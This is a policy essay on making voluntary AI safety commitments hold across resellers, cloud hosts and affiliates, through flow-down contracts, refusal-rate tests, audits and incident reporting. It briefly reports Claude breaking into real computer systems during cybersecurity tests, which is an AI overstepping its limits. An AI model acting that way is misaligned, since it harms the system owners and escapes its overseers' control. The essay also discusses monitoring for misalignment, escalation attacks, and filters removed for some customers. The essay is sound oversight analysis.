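Drafters can borrow from California's SB 53, which defines its own terms. They can also borrow from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that takes its main terms from the Act.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
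| What counts as release? | Making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it | First supplying the model on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free |
| Who is bound? | The developer; "affiliate" covers companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner | The "provider" that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name |
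| Is government use covered? | The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government | The Act leaves out AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

SB 53's definition of "deploy" is the best starting point for a voluntary commitment, because it covers handing a model to a partner as well as selling access to the public. It sensibly exempts sharing a model for evaluation, since a developer needs outside testers before it can decide whether the model is safe. But a partner could receive a model for evaluation and then offer it to its own users. A commitment can close this gap by treating any change of purpose as a new deployment.

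California's definition of "affiliate" is also broad, but the law uses it mainly to add up revenue. A developer counts as large, and has the heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting a sister company's revenue does not oblige it to follow the developer's safety framework. A voluntary commitment could use the same definition and add that duty.

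Training compute is a poor way to identify risky derivative models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its answers to train a small copy with 5 × 10²⁴. The original used twice California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the copy used only 5% of the threshold. The copy is therefore probably not covered, even if it has learned most of the original's hacking skills.

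### Building the text

The duties should therefore attach to the model and everything derived from it. A "covered model" would include any fine-tuned, distilled, compressed or renamed version made by the company or its distributors, until tests show that the version lacks the dangerous capability. This would include the small copy and a version that refuses less for one customer. For open models, the company can promise to publish the weights only if a private version without refusals, like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss, stays below the company's danger threshold.

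"Deployment" should mean giving anyone access for a purpose other than building or testing the model. Previews, codenamed trials, everyday use by staff and access for partners would all count, and so would each new channel, because its filters and records may differ. With a definition this wide, the duties have to vary with the type of deployment. A company shouldn't have to publish a safety report before an engineer can use a model to tidy up code, but controls against a model that escapes supervision matter as much inside the company as outside.

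A subsidiary can't make promises for its parent or for a sister company, so ideally the common owner signs the commitment. If it doesn't, the developer can promise to supply the model only to affiliates that have accepted the commitment in writing.

When the model passes through separate companies, the developer needs a flow-down clause. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so if a developer supplies a host, the host supplies a reseller and the reseller supplies a hospital, the developer's contract with the host doesn't bind the hospital. Each contract has to contain the duties and an obligation to put them in the next one. The final contract should also let the developer enforce the terms directly, since a reseller may not want to sue its own client. Only some duties need to be passed on. A florist with a chatbot doesn't need to test for biological risks, but it can agree to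 leave the filters on, report serious misuse and stop using the model when asked.

The contract should let the developer require the suspension of a single customer, a single product or the whole channel. If the developer can only withdraw its model from an entire cloud, it will hesitate to do so over one bad customer, because thousands of honest ones would lose access too.

Companies should list exemptions in a public register. Each entry would state which duty the company has lifted, for what kind of customer and why, what control replaces it, who approved the exemption and when it ends. A hypothetical entry might read: "Cybersecurity filters are off for accredited penetration-testing firms, which need to write working exploits. Account monitoring replaces the filters. The head of safeguards approved this exemption, which expires on 30 June 2027." The approver's bonus should not depend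 on the sale. A company that relaxed a safeguard under a competitor clause would also have to add an entry.

An expiry date makes the people who want a temporary exception argue for it again, instead of letting it last until somebody objects. Anthropic's zero-retention exemption for Fable on Amazon Bedrock already has one, 31 December 2026.

A partner should need the developer's written approval before each release, and the developer should withhold the weights or access until it approves. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India shows why an approval rule is weak if the developer doesn't withhold access. The contract should also limit refusals to safety reasons, set a deadline for the decision and send disputes to an outside expert.

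Finally, the company should announce amendments in advance. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days after the change. Signatories of the EU Code give the European Commission's AI Office their updated frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Under both rules, people learn of a change after the company has decided on it. A voluntary commitment could require 30 days' notice of any change that weakens a duty and let improvements take effect at once. It should also keep the old text in force for any model that has already triggered a duty under it, so the company can't escape a requirement by rewriting it.

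### One duty of the accord, rewritten

The accord's promise on hacking could become a duty like this:

> Before deploying a covered model, the company will privately test how well the model, with its refusals removed, can break into computer systems. If the model exceeds the company's published danger threshold, the company will ensure that every deployment filters hacking requests and keeps records that can reveal repeated misuse. It will supply the model to an affiliate, partner, host or reseller only after that organisation agrees in writing to keep these safeguards, to require them of its own customers, and to suspend any customer within 24 hours of the company's request. The only exceptions are those in the company's public register.

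Four invented cases, all involving a model above the threshold, show how this works.

| Case | Under the accord | Under the new clause |
|---|---|---|
| Preview: the company offers the model free for two weeks under a codename | Unclear whether this is "deployment" | The test and safeguards come first |
| Affiliate: a sister company puts the model in its social app with weaker filters | The sister company did not sign | It gets the model only if it agrees to keep the same filters |
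| Reseller: 400 firms share a reseller's account, and one of them attacks a bank | No duty on the reseller | The developer can demand a suspension, but cannot tell which firm to suspend |
| Government: an agency wants the model on a classified network without cybersecurity filters | No rule on exemptions | The company must refuse unless the register has an entry |

The clause handles the first two cases well. In the third, the developer could either have all 400 firms suspended, including 399 that did nothing wrong, or wait for the reseller to investigate. The clause should also require resellers to attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests. The developer would not need to know the customers' names.

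The government case is harder because the US government has already argued in court that a supplier's influence over its models is a security risk, so it is unlikely to accept suspension within 24 hours. The register entry would have to change that term as well as lift the filters, for example by requiring longer notice and letting the agency finish an operation already under way. An inspector with a security clearance would have to review any records that the developer cannot see. The agency would then have much looser terms than other customers, but the public would know that the arrangement exists, which safeguards it removes and when it ends.

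A company could also give the clause some legal force by putting it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This would help least for government use, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

### Objections

Companies may refuse to sign anything this strict. The EU Code offers some evidence on this because it is far more detailed than the accord. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral all committed to signing it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*. Meta was the only company to refuse outright, and it later signed the much vaguer accord. The Code's detail therefore seems to have deterred one major developer from signing the safety chapter.

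A strict voluntary pledge would probably lose more signatories than the Code, because the Code gives companies a convenient way to comply with a law that applies to them anyway. A drafter could limit the losses by applying the strict duties only to models above a danger threshold. Vague wording does not solve the problem of unwilling companies either. As Just Security argued about Trump's order of June 2026, a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The Cato Institute makes a similar point about new laboratories that never signed the accord. But flow-down clauses do help with distributors. Amazon would have to accept a signatory's terms to sell that signatory's model, even if Amazon had signed nothing itself.

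Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, said he and other drafters had recognised that voluntary pledges alone would not suffice, which was why President Joe Biden followed up with an executive order (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Trump later overrode the order. The accord itself says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, and precise clauses would give legislators wording to copy.

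Competition law limits how far developers can cooperate. American courts usually judge a supplier's restrictions on its own distributors by their overall effect on competition, but they are much more suspicious when rivals agree on whom to refuse to supply. A joint pledge should therefore specify the required safety result and let each company write its own contracts and choose its own distributors. A shared list of suspended customers would be riskier, although an independent body might be able to run one. Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that laboratories can cooperate on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the accord could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not challenge it, but that would not stop a private lawsuit or bind a later administration.

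Some exemptions also have to stay confidential. Naming the laboratories that use a model without biological filters would give thieves a list of targets, and a government may not want to reveal that an agency uses a particular model. In most of these cases, the register can describe the type of customer and the type of use without naming anyone. For the rest, a company could follow the rule in SB 53, which lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, explain why they removed it, and keep the full version for five years. The company could also publish the number of redacted entries, so that outsiders would notice if it rose from three to 60.

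Keeping the rules themselves secret is much harder to justify, because a company can't get its distributors to follow terms it isn't allowed to show them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August 2026 the US government was keeping its voluntary framework for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

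## How to check that a commitment holds in every channel

A reseller can sign a flow-down clause and still leave the filters off, so a developer also needs a way to check that its distributors comply. Outsiders have less evidence, usually only the documents that companies choose to publish.

### What public documents can show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year late, scored lowest, at 13%.

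The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed results give 23%, apparently because Palantir has full marks there, although the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence. The company may still have had the safeguard, since only the public reporting commitment required publication, and a company has good reason not to publish how it protects its weights from theft. A point is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers ignored leaks and press reports. News of an unapproved release, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, could not have lowered a score.

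The average score for watermarking was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of these got the points automatically. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores. They gave the ambiguity of the commitments as a main reason for the disagreement.

The study is of little use for checking deployment channels because it scored each company on its flagship model. A company could get full marks while a reseller sold the same model without filters.

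Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. Commitments should state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would suffice to show that a company has met it. They should target a particular company or layer of the supply chain, because in the 2023 text, companies that barely develop models promised to protect model weights. And the public should be able to verify them, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what each company did.

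The recommendation on targeting is the most useful one for distributors. A cloud host can promise to keep records, enforce filter settings and act on requests for suspension, but it can't usefully promise to red-team a model that another company trained. The reports would help too, although companies can give themselves too much credit. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme towards the commitments without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

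### An inventory of channels

Nobody can test a channel they don't know about, so checking starts with a list. Here is part of one for an invented developer.

| Channel | Who runs the filters | Who keeps the prompts | Exemptions | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own app | Developer | Developer, 30 days | None | 3 November |
| API | Developer | Developer, 30 days | 12 customers with no stored prompts | 3 November |
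| Cloud host | Host | Host, 30 days | Customers may loosen the filters | 14 June |
| Reseller | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Never |
| Staff use | None | Developer, 90 days | Filters off for all staff | Never |

The "unknown" entries show the developer where to look first. Each row should also list the exact model version and the person who can suspend access.

An auditor can check whether the list of channels is complete by comparing it with the company's invoices, because almost every outside channel brings in money. Free previews and internal use don't produce invoices, but they do use computing power, so the auditor can look for machines that run the model but don't match any entry on the list. No list can cover downloaded copies of open weights, so the developer can list only what it published and where.

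An honest search can still miss incidents if it relies on an incomplete list of records, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August only because it had to gather material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

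### The same test on every channel

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 500 harmful requests to the developer's app and to a partner's product. The app refuses 490 (98%) and the partner's product refuses 465 (93%), a gap of five percentage points.

Some of that gap could be luck, because a different set of 500 requests would have given slightly different results. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is √(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.93 × 0.07/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gap gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.6 points. Zero is well outside the interval, so the partner's product is very probably weaker on requests of this kind.

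A smaller test might not have settled the matter.

| Requests sent to each channel | 95% interval for a gap of five points |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.7 to 10.7 |
| 500 | 2.4 to 7.6 |
| 2,000 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because both sets answer the same requests, the evaluator can get a more precise result by comparing the answers request by request. If the 10 requests that got past the app also got past the partner's product, only 25 requests had different outcomes, and the interval narrows to about 3.1 to 6.9. All of these intervals are too narrow if the 500 requests are 50 questions in ten wordings each, because similar requests tend to succeed or fail together.

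Refusal rates also make the difference look smaller than it is. The partner's product gave 35 harmful answers, three and a half times as many as the app's 10, but its refusal rate was only five percentage points lower (93% compared with 98%).

To find the cause, the evaluator could send the same requests through the developer's API with the partner's system prompt. If the model also refuses about 465 there, the system prompt is the likely cause. If it refuses about 490, the evaluator should check the partner's filters or whether the partner is running an older version of the model.

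The evaluator should also send harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful set but be useless. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that an Anthropic post on safety tests recommended measuring both kinds of error (answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones), reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the test's settings so that others can repeat it. A published comparison of this kind might have settled the dispute over whether using the API had weakened Claude's answers about voting.

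A single comparison shows only how the channels performed in the week it was run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Sending even 50 known harmful requests through every channel each week would probably reveal a filter that has stopped working completely, though it would miss a subtler decline.

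### What a refusal test misses

People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, as Anthropic's post points out. A model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth, so tests need to cover whole conversations as well as single requests.

Even a test with long conversations would miss safeguards that act on accounts over time. A partner that refuses 93% of harmful requests and suspends abusive customers within an hour could be safer than a developer that refuses 98% and never suspends anyone. The test also can't show whether a partner vets its customers, because the evaluator already has an account.

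Staged misuse can fill part of this gap. With the developer's and the distributor's permission, testers open ordinary-looking accounts and use them as an attacker would, for example by sending hundreds of variations of one blocked request. They record how long each channel takes to suspend the accounts. Suppose they open ten accounts on each of two channels, and one channel suspends nine within a day while the other suspends two. If both channels were equally good at catching misuse, a difference this large would occur less than one time in a hundred, so a test with only a few accounts can reveal a large weakness in a channel.

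Permission is important because a volunteer who sends 500 harmful requests breaks nearly every provider's terms. Wang and colleagues cite research that found company policies discourage outside testing, partly because researchers fear legal action. But the staff who run the filters should not know which accounts belong to the testers, or they may watch those accounts more closely.

### Audits of distributors

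An auditor can examine things that a tester with an account cannot, such as the actual filter settings, the contracts between a reseller and its customers, and the record of what happened after each warning. The developer needs a contractual right to send an auditor to a partner, because the White House accord of September 2026 gives its external auditors no access to a partner's records.

Most audits rely on samples, which find common failures more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a reseller has 400 business customers and the auditor checks 40 at random. If 40 of the 400 are running the model without filters, the auditor has only about a 1% chance of missing them all. If only four are, that chance rises to about 65%. For dangerous capabilities, where a single unfiltered customer may be enough to cause serious harm, the auditor should also check the accounts with the most unusual patterns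 of use.

Hosts can fairly object that a large cloud platform offers models from dozens of developers and can't let each of them inspect its data centres and read its customers' records. A shared audit would be more practical. One independent firm could examine the host once a year and tell each developer how the host handled that developer's model, without passing on any prompts.

### Incident reports and disclosures by staff

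Tests and audits are occasional, so the developer also needs to hear about failures as they happen. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a partner that accidentally ran a model without filters for a month, with no known victim, would probably have nothing to report. A flow-down clause can set a lower threshold by requiring the partner to tell the developer about any safeguard that fails, even if nobody exploited the failure.

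Victims can't be relied on to report a break-in. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, writes that when Anthropic contacted organisations that Claude had broken into, the two it reached hadn't noticed. Anthropic had found those break-ins only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records.

For the same reason, the number of reports from a channel is a poor measure of its safety. If the API produces 40 reports a year and a reseller produces none, the reseller's customers may misuse the model less, or the reseller may not be looking for misuse. The developer can tell which by checking whether the reseller detected the staged misuse.

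Some failures come to light only because an employee speaks up, which is how an OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's India test. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

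The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover a contractor, an engineer at a reseller, or a salesperson who learns that a favoured customer has no filters. A developer could extend similar protection through contracts that bar distributors from punishing staff who report a broken safeguard to the developer. Companies reasonably worry that staff will leak trade secrets or raise false alarms, and sending reports to an independent recipient bound to confidentiality can reduce both risks.

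### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

The tools above work only if someone can see the evidence and publish an honest account of it. METR's recent work on Anthropic is the best available example of how much an outside reviewer can do.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

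The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, the internal version was valuable because it contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A review like this can find that a company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, or that its public account is more favorable than its private one. It can't establish that the private account is true, because the reviewers didn't test the safeguards or search the records themselves. Because the review was about misalignment, it also doesn't show that a cloud host or reseller keeps the filters on.

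Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication review. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers might never have learned of a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

METR then got much more access but could publish much less of what it found. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers analysed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave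 readers relying on METR's judgement.

METR had negotiated a partial remedy, which other reviewers should copy. It was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing, although they still can't check it.

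There is good evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR later agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

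METR's position is still weaker than a regulator's. Donations fund METR and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access remains at the company's discretion, which gives METR far less independence than a bank examiner has. A reviewer that wants continued access has some reason to be tactful. Deployment channels are harder to check, because Anthropic can let METR into its own offices but needs Amazon's or Google's agreement to show it the records on their clouds.

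### When a broken promise becomes a legal matter

In the United States, a company that breaks a voluntary promise may also violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. The test is therefore well suited to promises that a company keeps only on some channels. Suppose a developer advertises that its model "never helps anyone build a weapon" but knows that a partner sells the model without filters. The FTC could argue that the claim misled the partner's customers, even if it was accurate for the developer's own app.

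Facebook provides a precedent that also involved third parties. In 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had let users restrict their information to friends while still sharing it with outside apps those friends used. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. As in this case, the FTC's largest penalties for deception tend to come after a company has broken an earlier settlement.

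AI safety promises are harder to enforce this way. A pledge to a government may never have influenced a customer's decision, and a company can defend a vague pledge by reading it generously. An honest prediction that turned out wrong is also not a misleading claim.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A day earlier, company leaders had signed the White House accord, which President Trump described as "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency is examining possible unfair and deceptive practices, which can include misleading the public about what a product can do, as The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* explains. The FTC took its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed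 the Hugging Face attack in July.

The FTC later sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC requested documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The day before that report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The subpoenas suggest that it was still collecting evidence.

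The investigation may not reach deployment channels. In 2024 the FTC opened a competition inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. Keith reports that the new investigation concentrates on consumer risks rather than on those partnerships. The request for marketing materials is still a warning to companies that make broad safety claims, because the FTC can compare their advertising with their own incident records.

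SB 53 is more direct. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law enforces whichever document a company designates as its framework, which may not be its best-known one. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an exchange described by thezvi, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company has an understandable reason to promise more in a voluntary policy than in one a court can enforce, since it might otherwise drop its more ambitious goals. But a customer who has read only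 the voluntary policy may overestimate what the state can enforce.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer, and researchers have measured the results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members of their trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning.

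Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American plants must report their emissions, to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. The industry was getting cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

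Later studies mostly support them on pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that joining raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. But they also found that membership cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, we should expect AI companies to keep their promises best where a failure would hurt them directly, as in an app with their name on it, and worst in a reseller's product that few people connect with them.

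Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in 2003 and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped a programme avoid attracting the worst polluters. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American plants that had promised the government they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had a bad record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. The findings on inspections and threats are compatible, because a company that signs willingly may still need to know that somebody will notice if it stops complying. For AI pledges, this favours frequent inspection over pressing reluctant companies to sign.

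Responsible Care later added outside certification of its members' management systems. But how much an audit helps depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a factory had met the legal limit when it had not. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

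A similar arrangement could work for AI distributors. Developers and hosts would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Auditors would still need access to records on every channel, and only the contracts can guarantee that access.

King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made every large plant publish comparable figures, whether or not it belonged to the programme. Nobody could do the same study of AI companies today, because they don't publish comparable figures for each deployment channel. Publishing refusal rates, the time taken to suspend staged attackers and the number of customers with exemptions would be a reasonable start.
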